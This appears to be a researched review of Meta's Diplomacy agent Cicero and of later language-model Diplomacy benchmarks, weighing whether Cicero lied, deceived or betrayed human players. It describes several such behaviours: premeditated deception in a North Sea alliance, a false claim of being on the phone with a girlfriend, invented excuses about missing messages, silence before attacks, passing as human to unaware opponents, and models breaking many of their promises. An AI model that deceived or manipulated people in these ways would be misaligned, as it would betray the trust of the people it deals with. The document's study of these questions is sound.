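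Simpler rules block insults, repeated messages and remarks about topics such as time zones or previous games. The training data contains many such remarks, but Cicero has no facts to base them on.

Some errors still got through. Meta's announcement of the agent, *CICERO* (2022), includes an exchange in which Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move. Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

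### Changed plans and missing information

Even when the filters work, a message only has to fit Cicero's plan at the moment it is sent. Suppose Cicero promises to support France into Belgium, and a minute later Germany makes a better offer. Cicero may replace the support order, and its design does not require it to tell France. Cicero would then have broken its promise, but the promise was not a lie, because it matched the plan when Cicero sent it.

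When Cicero chooses its final orders, it gives its earlier messages some weight by adding a small bonus for orders that a person would be likely to give after the same conversations. A small gain in expected score can outweigh this bonus. For example, a person who had said what Cicero said might be ten times as likely to keep a promise as to break it. By the published formula, Cicero would still break the promise if that raised its expected score by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

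The planner also failed to account for much of the harm a broken promise can do. It estimated the value of future positions with a network whose input included the board but not the conversations. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. It therefore could not properly weigh a small gain now against the loss of an ally's trust.

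Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, and players had only a few minutes to talk. To save time, the researchers ran each of its six conversations on a separate machine, and a message from one player did not interrupt Cicero while it was writing to another. Cicero could therefore finish a message to France without taking account of what Germany had just said.

Cicero can also mislead by leaving things out. In the example where it plays England, one plan is to convoy an army to Norway and attack Russia by moving to the Barents Sea. Another is to convoy the army to Norway and support France into Belgium instead. In both cases, the language model writes the same message to Russia, asking whether Russia would mind an English army in Norway. The question fits both plans, but under the first it leaves out the more threatening move, the one to the Barents Sea.

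The third filter encourages such omissions because it favours messages that leave the recipient poorly prepared for Cicero's plan. Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero often stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them or do something else they would dislike. He said the language model wrote honest candidate messages and the filter rejected them all. The published version of the filter drops only three candidates out of eight, so it does not fully explain why Cicero stopped writing.

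On the next turn, Cicero quite often apologised for not having seen the player's message in time and said it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks Cicero learned this from people, who often say such things after a silence. Players often accepted the excuse and went on working with Cicero, which by then was in a better position. The excuse was false if Cicero had taken the message into account when it planned. An intent contains only orders for the current turn and the next few, so tying messages to intents does not make Cicero truthful about the past, its reasons or what other players have said.

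### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 a game. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after the in-game year 1908, which kept them under two hours. The researchers used sum-of-squares scoring.

Cicero averaged 25.8%, about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues stress that Cicero scored more than twice the human average, but a high score for Cicero automatically lowers the other six players' average.

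| Participants | Cicero's rank by average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10th of 83 |
| Played at least two games | 4th of 46 |
| Played at least five games | 2nd of 19 |

The second row is the basis for the researchers' statement that Cicero finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Six of the nine people ahead of it in the full ranking had played only one game, so luck probably had a large effect on their scores. The person who beat it among the regular players averaged 35% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The tournament ranked its 21 participants by their best three games.

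The researchers did not tell the opponents that they were playing against an AI. The website has a general statement that it takes part in AI research, but players could not see one another's usernames. The researchers wanted to avoid a problem from an earlier experiment without messages, in which several people had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it. They also wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person. One player mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game, but nobody did during play. The researchers told everyone after the experiment ended and asked for permission before publishing conversations.

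The short turns probably helped Cicero avoid detection. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that people overlooked its mistakes because they were in a hurry and sometimes made similar ones themselves. The researchers expect games with longer negotiations to be harder for Cicero because players discuss more detailed plans.

Some evidence suggests that talking helped Cicero coordinate. The researchers counted how often Cicero supported another player's move, or another player supported Cicero's, and the supported move took place. This happened 2.6 times a game with Cicero's final orders, and would have happened 2.1 times with the orders it had planned before anyone spoke. The people in the same games averaged 3.5.

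It is less clear that the intents helped Cicero to score more points. The researchers did not test a version without intents against people, and their tests among programs found no benefit:

| One agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

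The imitation agents are a poor substitute for people because they cooperated with whoever wrote to them most, almost regardless of what the messages said. They did this because in human games, players who exchange many friendly messages are usually allies. The full version of Cicero may have done slightly worse than the version without filters because the filters blocked some of its messages. Sending more messages was much less effective at winning over copies of Cicero, presumably because they also took into account what each player stood to gain.

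Brown described the league result as strong human-level performance, but not superhuman. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later pointed out that the result did not show whether Cicero succeeded because of its conversation or its choice of moves.

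## Whether Cicero was honest and whether its words helped it win

Cicero's developers tied its messages to its plans and described the result as largely honest. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read transcripts of its games and concluded in *AI Deception* that it was an expert liar. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as lying when a program may make a new plan after every message. A separate question is whether Cicero's messages did much to help it win. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure both its honesty and its influence in games against people.

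### Lies, broken commitments and betrayals

A player breaks a commitment by saying they will take an action and then not taking it, whatever the reason. Wongkamjan and colleagues turn this into a test a computer can run, which counts a commitment as broken if the action in the message is missing from the player's final orders. Agreeing to another player's proposal also counts as a commitment.

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants the listener to believe. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, with or without a false statement. Betrayal means acting against a player after leading them to expect cooperation.

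These often occur together, but any of them can occur without some of the others. Suppose England and France have agreed to live in peace, and the English Channel lies between them:

| What England does | Broken commitment | Lie | Deception | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to stay out of the Channel while planning to enter it, then enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promises sincerely, changes its plan too late to tell France, and enters | Yes | No | No | Yes |
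| Promises to support a French army but types the wrong province | Yes | No | No | No |
| Says truthfully that one fleet is going north, so that France won't expect the other to enter the Channel, then enters | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agrees sincerely to stay out, decides to enter, and keeps quiet so that France stays unprepared | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The third row would be a lie if England invented the typing error to excuse a deliberate attack. The fourth row applies only if England had made no specific promise about the Channel. In the last row, the original agreement was honest, and the deception begins when England decides to let France go on believing it.

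An outsider often can't tell whether a player lied or changed plans after making a promise. In one of Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. The person playing France agreed, labelled the reply truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. If the label was right, France changed its plan after replying.

Researchers also define deception differently. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception even if the player did not mean to mislead, because the other player may still rely on the old plan. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They chose this definition to avoid having to decide whether a program has beliefs or goals.

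The narrower definitions can also apply to Cicero, at least when it writes about its own orders. Cicero has a plan when it sends a message, so a message that contradicts the plan is the nearest thing to a lie. To deceive on purpose, Cicero would have to choose a message because of the false belief it would cause.

### The case against Cicero

Park and colleagues begin with the developers' claims. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Mike Lewis, one of the developers, wrote that it was designed never to backstab intentionally.

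They then defined an honest commitment as one the speaker means when making it and later keeps. They searched the published transcripts for both kinds of failure and found several.

Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea, then promised England help if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that England was expecting Cicero's support and that they could go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero had arranged the attack before it made the promise.

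In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to fight. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

In the last example, which does not involve orders, Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this answer may have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

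Park and colleagues conclude from these cases that Cicero deceived people despite its developers' efforts to prevent it. The transcripts show that it could leave players with badly mistaken beliefs, but not how often this happened, because Park and colleagues picked out examples and did not count the promises that Cicero kept. The transcripts also don't establish that the deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game, in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Cicero also scored well in many other games.

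### "Sometimes it changes its mind"

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the second half of Lewis's statement in full. He wrote that all of Cicero's messages "correspond to actions it currently plans to take", but that it sometimes changes its mind. The developers' Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, likewise said that Cicero did not always follow through but did not intentionally lie.

This is the strongest reply to Park and colleagues, and it can be applied even to the North Sea case. Cicero makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it could have planned the attack while writing to Germany, dropped the plan while writing to England, and returned to it when Germany wrote again. Each message would then have matched Cicero's plan at the time. Park and colleagues say the order of the messages rules this out, but it only makes it less likely.

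*We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the dispute, accepts that each message could technically have matched Cicero's intention at the time, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. An intention has to last long enough for others to rely on it. If Cicero's intentions could reverse several times in a few minutes, that match was of little use to England, which left itself open to attack either way.

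A series of reversals is one possible explanation. Another is that the promise to England was a mistake by the language model, which sometimes contradicted the plan it had been given. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that some of these contradictory messages got past the filters.

It was also a conditional promise, to help if somebody moved into the North Sea. Cicero's plans are lists of orders and cannot express conditions, so the language model could write a conditional promise that the plan neither supported nor clearly contradicted.

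Promises about later turns had an even weaker connection to Cicero's planning. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the planner chose orders only for the current turn and, to save time, used a network that imitated people to fill in the next few moves. When Cicero promised to leave a border empty next year, it was therefore saying what a person in its position might say. Lewis's claim that its messages matched its current plans can be true only for the current turn, and many of the promises that matter most in Diplomacy are about later ones.

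The value filter, which removed messages that would harm Cicero's position, could have favoured misleading ones. If Cicero was about to attack England, a message that falsely reassured England would score higher than one that admitted the attack. The filter for contradictions was supposed to remove the false reassurance, but it sometimes failed.

If this happened, Cicero would have sent a false message partly because of its effect on England, without having planned to lie. That comes close to deliberate deception. But the value filter acted on only a minority of messages and removed only the worst few candidates, so it had limited influence on any one message. We would need a log of Cicero's plans and candidate messages, not just the transcript, to tell which explanation is right for the North Sea.

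*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern, who argued more generally when Cicero came out that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property". A planner that makes no statements and a language model that describes the current plan can together produce an agent that people shouldn't trust. Gwern also speculated that training might have taught Cicero to favour honest statements that later created chances for betrayal. This is less likely, because the copies of Cicero exchanged no messages in self-play, so the planner could not learn which words led to a profitable attack.

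### What an honest player owes after changing plans

Park and colleagues' second condition, that an honest commitment must be kept, is too strict. *We need to talk about Cicero* compares two people who each agree to share a flat with a friend. One says yes after signing for another place, which is a lie. The other means it, but pulls out after getting a dream job in another town. The second person has broken a commitment but has not been dishonest, as long as they tell their friend promptly.

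Cicero often failed this last test. According to the essay, it never warned an ally when its plan changed. Diplomacy players who announce every attack in advance seldom succeed, so people don't usually do this either. Cicero's silence was normal play, but it is a reason to call the agent truthful about its current orders rather than honest in general.

The changing-plan defence does not excuse the girlfriend remark, which was about the past and was false when Cicero made it. The language model had learned such small talk from human players, so the remark was probably not a calculated attempt to seem human. Bakhtin and colleagues blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such talk, but this remark got through.

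The excuse left the player with a false belief. Under the narrower definition, it was a false statement but not clearly a lie, because Cicero had no record of where it had been. Park and colleagues' definition can include the excuse, because they count imitating human text as an outcome other than the truth.

Cicero's explanation to Russia raises a similar problem. Cicero's planner predicts what Russia will do, but the plan it gives the language model contains only orders, not reasons. The planner may have predicted an attack, but the message is not good evidence that it did, because the language model would have had to supply the reason itself.

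### Why the developers gave up on lying

The developers had a practical reason to make Cicero truthful. In an account published in 2026, Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that the developers matched Cicero's messages to its plans because lying works in Diplomacy only when used sparingly. Each lie makes the victim less likely to trust the liar again.

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a more revealing explanation from Adam Lerer, another developer. He said Cicero was not good at estimating how much a particular lie would hurt its chances of cooperating with the victim later, which was one reason the team "abandoned" deception. A player who can't estimate this harm will lie too often. But an agent with better foresight might find some lies worth telling, so Cicero's success does not show that honesty is always the best strategy.

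Goff, the Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, even if it openly told a player that it was attacking them. He said it learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly.

Goff's account is hard to reconcile with some of the others. If admitting an attack did no harm, the developers had little reason to build a filter to stop Cicero from admitting one. Goff's account also fits poorly with the silences before attacks that Zijlstra described. Zijlstra said that Cicero also sometimes went silent after an ally rejected its plan and suggested a worse one, and that its excuse of having missed the message worked less well when repeated on the same player.

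The two men may have had different situations in mind, or different versions of the program. Neither gives figures, and the developers did not publish a comparison between an honest Cicero and one that could lie. Their statements are good evidence of why they designed it as they did, but weaker evidence that honesty helped it win more games.

### Twenty-four games with people who knew

To collect data that the argument over transcripts lacked, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero playing the remaining powers. People filled 69 of the 168 seats and Cicero filled 99. The human players came from online Diplomacy forums and were paid at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Unlike the opponents in Meta's league, they knew that some of the other players were programs.

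Before each round of negotiation, the people entered the orders they would give if nobody spoke. The researchers recorded the same information from Cicero's planner. The players then had ten minutes to talk. People labelled each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and marked each message they received as a lie or the truth. They also guessed which of their opponents were programs. The players sent 27,665 messages in total. Cicero sent about 205 per seat in each game, and people about 107.

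A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero filled 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did with every one of the seven powers, although its lead ranged from 0.2 centres as Italy to 6.9 as Austria. Some of these averages are based on very few games; for example, only five people played England.

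The researchers also report that people became fairly good at recognising Cicero. Players' F-score, which combines the share of their suspects that really were programs with the share of programs they identified, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game, out of a maximum of 1.

The final score does not show that people could tell Cicero from a human player. In a game with three people, each of them faces four Ciceros and two other people, so someone who guessed that all six opponents were Cicero would get an F-score of 0.8, if the score is based on finding the programs. The rise during the game suggests that people became more willing to call an opponent a program.

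The table shows the main results by the sender and recipient of each message. The percentages for broken commitments come from a computer program, and the last column shows how often attempts at persuasion succeeded.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Recipient thought it a lie | Broken commitments | Successful persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 14.4% | 0.76% | 10.9% |
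| Person to person | 2,276 | 7.1% | 1.54% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | Not recorded | 1.22% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | Not recorded | 0.58% | 7.0% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, but the program found that Cicero broke its commitments to them half as often.

### Suspicion was a poor guide

The people in these games were very bad at spotting lies. They labelled 45 of the messages they sent one another as lies. Recipients caught five of these and wrongly suspected 157 other messages. Marking the same number of messages at random would have caught about three of the lies.

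So the 14.4% figure reflects how people saw Cicero more than how often it lied. They knew that programs were playing and may have taken a confused message for a dishonest one. In a survey after the games, people agreed in 45% of responses that human players communicated transparently, but in only 17% that the AI players did.

People lied more to Cicero than to one another. They labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero (5.3%) as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues give lower figures, 3.7% and 0.6%, because they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. The researchers think people lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge. That belief was reasonable because Cicero did not consider past conversations when estimating its future prospects.

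Lies and broken commitments were largely separate. In a sample of 1,611 messages from people, the senders labelled 75 as lies and an expert reader identified 16. Only three messages were on both lists. Senders often lied about alliances, which an outsider could not check. In other cases, they labelled a promise as truthful and then broke it. A low rate of broken commitments is therefore weak evidence that a player, including Cicero, rarely lies.

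### How far to trust the rates of broken commitments

To find broken commitments, the researchers had experts translate thousands of messages from earlier games into a structured form that records who will do what. They then trained a model to do the same for new messages and compared the promised moves with the final orders.

The program made many mistakes. In a check of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39, and experts agreed with 20 of those flags. It missed another eight. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 0.51, and its recall, the share of real cases that it found, was 0.71.

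Some of the false alarms came from misreading a promise. In one case, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agreed if an attack dislodged its unit. The program classified this as a promise to move to Serbia, and counted it as broken when Italy did not. The program could also miss dishonesty in longer discussions, because it looked back only one message, and it could not detect a false offer of alliance that mentioned no particular move.

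These errors affect the comparison between Cicero and people, but how they do so depends on what one assumes:

| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the program found | 0.76% | 1.54% |
| Corrected, if half the flags are wrong in both groups | 0.55% | 1.1% |
| Corrected, if a kept promise or harmless remark is equally likely to be flagged in both groups | 0.51% | 1.6% |

Cicero has the lower rate of broken promises under both assumptions. It could lose this advantage if the program missed a much larger share of Cicero's broken promises than of people's, and the published check does not give separate results for Cicero and people. The experts also found only 28 real cases, so the corrections are rough.

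A rate per message also favours a talkative player, because most messages contain no promise. Cicero wrote almost twice as much as people did. The program flagged 1.3 broken commitments per game for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person, counting commitments to everyone they wrote to. More of Cicero's flags are probably false alarms, because it sent more messages that could set one off. The best comparison would be the share of promises that Cicero and people each broke, but Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report how many promises there were.

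These figures do not suggest that Cicero broke its word more often than people did, and they give some evidence that it did so less often. They are still compatible with Park and colleagues' examples. Cicero sent about 130 messages in each of Meta's league games, so a rate of 0.76% would mean about one broken commitment per game. A single broken commitment could matter more than all the promises Cicero kept if it let Cicero take an undefended centre from an ally.

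We can't tell from the study how often Cicero lied about its orders, in the strict sense of sending a message that didn't match its plan at the time. A broken commitment is a mismatch between a message and the final orders. Cicero could break few commitments and still mislead people in other ways, such as by keeping quiet or inventing a reason for an attack.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, was much harsher in an interview for *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), calling Cicero's messages "garbage" and saying they did not reflect what it was doing. Many of the messages may well have been confused or empty, but the published rates do not support the claim that they did not reflect Cicero's actions. If Cicero's statements about its moves had little to do with its orders, the program should have found far more broken commitments.

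### Whether Cicero could change people's minds

Persuasion means getting another player to take an action they had not planned to take. This is harder to measure than a broken commitment because it requires knowing the original plan, which is why the researchers asked for orders before anyone spoke. They count a suggested action *a* as successful persuasion if

$$a \notin A_{\text{intent}} \quad \text{and} \quad a \in A_{\text{final}}$$

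where *A*<sub>intent</sub> is the recipient's set of planned orders and *A*<sub>final</sub> is the set they finally gave. For example, suppose Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea. England suggests Sweden instead, and Germany goes there. England has persuaded Germany. If Germany had planned to go to Sweden all along, the suggestion would not count as a success.

The program that detected persuasion was more reliable than the one that detected broken commitments, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. Cicero and people both attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages. Attempts to persuade people succeeded 21.1% of the time when made by other people and 10.9% of the time when made by Cicero.

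Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero is less persuasive than people. It was less persuasive in these games, but its messages may not be the only reason, because players who thought they were talking to a program may have discounted what it said. The opponents in Meta's league had no warning that they were talking to a program, so Cicero may have persuaded them more often.

Cicero's way of choosing requests could also have lowered its score. It asks only for orders that the recipient is already reasonably likely to give, which is a sensible way to find an agreement, but some recipients will have planned those orders anyway. If the researchers counted such requests as attempts, they counted them as failures, even though a request can help by confirming a plan so that both players can rely on it.

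The measure can also overstate a message's effect. Germany might switch to Sweden because of something Russia said, and the measure would still count a success for England if England had suggested the same move. This error affects both people and Cicero, so it does not obviously explain the gap between them.

People also rarely persuaded Cicero, changing its orders in only 8.6% of their attempts. The planning that protects it from bad requests may also make it less likely to do an ally a favour.

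### Talking to copies of itself

To test whether communication helped Cicero to win, Wongkamjan and colleagues had it play 180 games against itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four stayed silent. The researchers divided the games equally among three kinds of communication:

- Cicero's ordinary messages.
- Only the information about game actions, without the rest of the conversation.
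- Random messages from old human games, matched to the sender, the recipient and the year.

The random messages looked like conversation but usually had nothing to do with the current position. If the content of Cicero's messages mattered, the random messages should have led to much worse results.

None of the three versions clearly did better than the one that sent random messages. The best of them, which sent only information about actions, gained 0.2 more supply centres, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres, about 14 times that difference.

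The experiment gives no evidence that Cicero's ordinary conversation helped it more than random remarks did. But it cannot rule out a gain of 0.9 centres, which would be substantial, since an average player has just under five.

Copies of Cicero have unusually little need to talk to each other. They use the same networks to predict what players will do, so each can already predict the others' plans fairly well. They also discount a proposal if the player making it would do better by acting differently. A message is useful to them only if it adds information they can't get from the board, and Cicero's messages may seldom have done so.

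Communication can still help similar agents. Kramár and colleagues' negotiators won far more often than silent agents that chose moves in the same way, but the software enforced the negotiators' contracts, while Cicero's copies could only make promises.

Conversation could be more valuable with people than with copies of Cicero. People do not share Cicero's predictions, so they may need to hear a plan before they can support it. They may also distrust a neighbour who never writes, or feel some obligation to one who has been friendly. In Meta's league, talking seems to have helped Cicero coordinate with people. But in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, players agreed that they enjoyed talking to Cicero in only 14% of survey responses.

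Lee presents the self-play games as a sign that negotiation contributes little to Cicero's success, but this is still a guess for games against people. Cicero won most of those games while persuading people only about half as well as they persuaded one another, which suggests that its choice of moves accounted for much of its success. However, it could talk in all 24 games, so there is no evidence of how it would have done without talking.

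Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed another five to ten games against people, in which Cicero could send only information about moves. This would be a more direct test, though a small one. If Cicero normally wins about five games in six, winning only seven out of ten could easily be bad luck. Testing whether conversation matters would also require a version that sends no messages, and enough games to detect a modest difference.

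## How general language models play, promise and betray

Cicero's language model learned from human Diplomacy games, and a separate program chose Cicero's orders. General language models, the kind people use to answer questions or write code, have no special training for Diplomacy. They choose the orders and write the messages themselves, and nothing forces the orders to match the messages.

Richelieu, a language-model agent from 2024, improved by playing against itself, and Xu and colleagues fine-tuned DipLLM to give orders without talking. Both needed training specific to Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that lets almost any language model play full-press Diplomacy without such training, and used it to study how well the models play and how often they break their promises.

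### Turning the board into text

The software, called a harness, describes the map in words. For each province, it lists the owner, the units there, the bordering provinces, and the shortest routes to the nearest foreign units and supply centres. A model playing Italy might read that its army in Venice borders Tyrolia, which is empty, and Trieste, which contains an Austrian fleet. The model also receives recent orders, its current goals and a private diary. It rates its relationship with each other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.

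A turn works as follows:

1. All seven models write messages at the same time, either to one player or to everyone. They do this for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Each model sums up the talks in its diary. It also writes down what it intends to do, including whether it means to keep its agreements.
3. Each model receives a list of legal orders and chooses one for each of its units.
4. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the harness asks again. If that fails too, the unit holds.

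Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) printed the prompts in an earlier version of the paper, and some details affect how to read the results. The list of legal orders leaves out supports for other players' units, with a note that the model can work these out by checking which units are next to its own. Supports are the orders that matter most to an ally, and this omission makes them among the hardest to write.

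The diary prompt also tells the model that it will not see the full record of the talks when it chooses its orders, so it must write down anything important. A model that leaves a promise out of its diary may simply forget it. How often this happened is unclear, because the template for choosing orders has a space for the current round's messages.

In their standard prompts, Duffy and colleagues set "world domination" as the goal and tell the model to expand aggressively and avoid holding, though they call these prompts minimal and say they wanted to avoid biasing the models. The results therefore describe models told to attack.

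### Twenty games as France

To compare models, the researchers always had the tested model play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly weak model with 24 billion parameters. Each model played 20 games, with three rounds of messages a turn, and the games ran until 1925 unless somebody won first. The score was

$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + C + W\,(Y_{\text{max}} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

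*Y*<sub>alive</sub> is the year in which France was eliminated, or the final year if it survived. *C* is its number of supply centres at that point. *W* is 1 if France won and 0 otherwise, so the last term rewards an early win. The published scores make sense only if the years count from 1900. France then gets 10 points if it is eliminated in 1910, 35 if it survives to 1925 with ten centres, and 53 if it wins in 1915 with 18.

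The table shows the scores next to each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a general ranking in which people vote for the better of two models' answers.

| Model | Chatbot Arena rating | Diplomacy score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1451 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1420 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1409 | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 1396 | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1330 | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1316 | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
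| Qwen3-235B | 1397 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 1345 | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1319 | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1329 | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 1349 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1340 | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The top six models are too close together to rank with confidence. They are clearly ahead of the bottom five, though the gap looks smaller than it is because France gets 25 points just for surviving. If Gemma-3-12B survived every game without winning, it finished with an average of 4.4 centres, up from three at the start.

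The correlation between the two rankings is 0.65, so the general rating accounts for about 42% of the variation in Diplomacy scores. Llama-3.3-70B is the most obvious exception, with the lowest rating of the twelve models but the sixth-best Diplomacy score.

The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Most models made more errors as they gained units, although o3 hardly did. Invalid orders are a serious handicap in Diplomacy, where a single one can ruin an attack that depends on three units.

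The benchmark measures how quickly a model can overrun weak neighbours from one of the seven starting positions, not how it would do against equals or people. The researchers kept it small partly to limit costs, as testing o3 cost about $250.

### What happened when nobody could talk

The two best models were o3 and Kimi-K2. The other players continued to rate o3 fairly well even when it had a large army, but they rated Kimi-K2 much lower. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether o3's alliances were hurting its results by making it reluctant to take its allies' centres, so they ran the benchmark again without messages.

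Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a gap that chance would produce about 2% of the time. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be luck (*p* = 0.79). The researchers think this suggests that o3 plays better when it has no agreements to respect.

Talking may have helped Kimi-K2 rather than hindered o3, since the comparison gives only the gap between the two models. The gap may also not have changed at all. The measured gap was 2.45 points larger in silence, but the published *p*-values imply a standard error of roughly 2.8 points for that difference.

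### Prompts that turn defenders into attackers

The models played their first games very passively. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, which rarely wins anything. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times, more forcefully each time. They first told the model to support its own attacks first and its allies' moves second, which cut holds to 45.8%. Next they told it that nearly every hold was a wasted turn, which cut holds to 40.8%. Finally, they told it that holding never wins and that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Holds fell to 24.1%, and moves rose to 66.1%.

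The third version of the prompt also helped Devstral-Small, which won nine out of ten games as France, up from three out of ten. A difference this large is unlikely to be luck, even with so few games. But the new prompt also included more examples of support orders and asked the model to name the centres it would capture, so the more aggressive tone may not explain all of the improvement.

The researchers tested smaller changes by replaying a single turn many times, a method they call Critical State Analysis. It uses about one eightieth of the text that full games would need. With Devstral-Small playing every power, more orders succeeded when the prompt repeated the possible moves in a short list and when it explained supports with 12 examples. Leaving out the orders from earlier turns also helped, because those orders tended to sway the models. The explanation of supports mainly helped ordinary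 moves succeed and did little for the supports themselves.

Larger models also responded to aggressive prompts. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, published in August 2025, reported that such a prompt turned GPT-5 from an easily beaten player into a strong one. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the standard prompt, and o3 led overall. A model's style of play in these games therefore depends partly on a few sentences the experimenter wrote, so it is risky to treat that style as the model's character.

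### Counting broken promises

Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises four models made when playing France, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages to find promises and sort them into four kinds. If it found several possible promises, the researchers used the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared that promise with France's next set of orders and judged whether France had kept it.

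The researchers' "betrayal rates" are rates of broken commitments, because the judges did not have to establish why France failed to act as promised. The averages ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. In the table, the first number is the percentage of promises the model broke, and the number in brackets is the percentage of its promises that were of that kind. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

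| Kind of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality: staying out of a conflict | 10 (42) | 25 (49) | 23 (32) | 30 (30) |
| Defence: not attacking, or protecting | 19 (15) | 34 (8) | 29 (28) | 49 (13) |
| Offence: attacking together | 60 (25) | 62 (26) | 78 (5) | 62 (48) |
| Support for another unit | 66 (18) | 74 (18) | 76 (35) | 72 (8) |
| All promises | 34 | 44 | 46 | 51 |
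| All, if each kind were equally common | 39 | 49 | 52 | 53 |

Kimi-K2's high overall rate of broken promises is partly due to the kinds of promises it made. Nearly half were promises to attack together, which every model usually broke. If all four kinds were equally common, its rate would be less than two points above Mistral-Small's, not five. The mix of promises does not explain Gemini's low rate, because Gemini broke every kind of promise less often than the other three models did.

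All four models broke most of their promises to support or attack, but kept most of their promises of neutrality and defence. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models have some understanding of how much a promise limits their strategy, and break the most restrictive ones.

### Betrayal or incompetence

A simpler explanation for this pattern is that a player can usually keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires one particular order, correctly written, in the right turn. A player that forgot all its promises and moved at random would therefore break almost every promise of support and keep most promises to stay out of a province.

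The models kept more of their promises than this forgetful player. They kept between 24% and 34% of their promises of support, which is hard to explain by chance. Either the promises partly influenced their orders, or the models promised things they already planned to do.

Models could break promises by accident in many ways. The list of orders did not include support for an ally, so a model had to work out that order itself. If it got the order wrong twice or ran out of time, the harness made the unit hold. The second judge was told to count a failure to provide promised support as a violation. Mistral-Small's passivity may explain why it broke 78% of its promises to attack together. Before the researchers improved its prompts, it ordered fewer than half its units to move.

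The judges' instructions also defined promises loosely, including implicit agreements beginning with "Let's" or "We should" and general statements about future cooperation. If France wrote "We should deal with Germany" and then spent the turn preparing, the first judge could record a promise to attack and the second could record that France had broken it.

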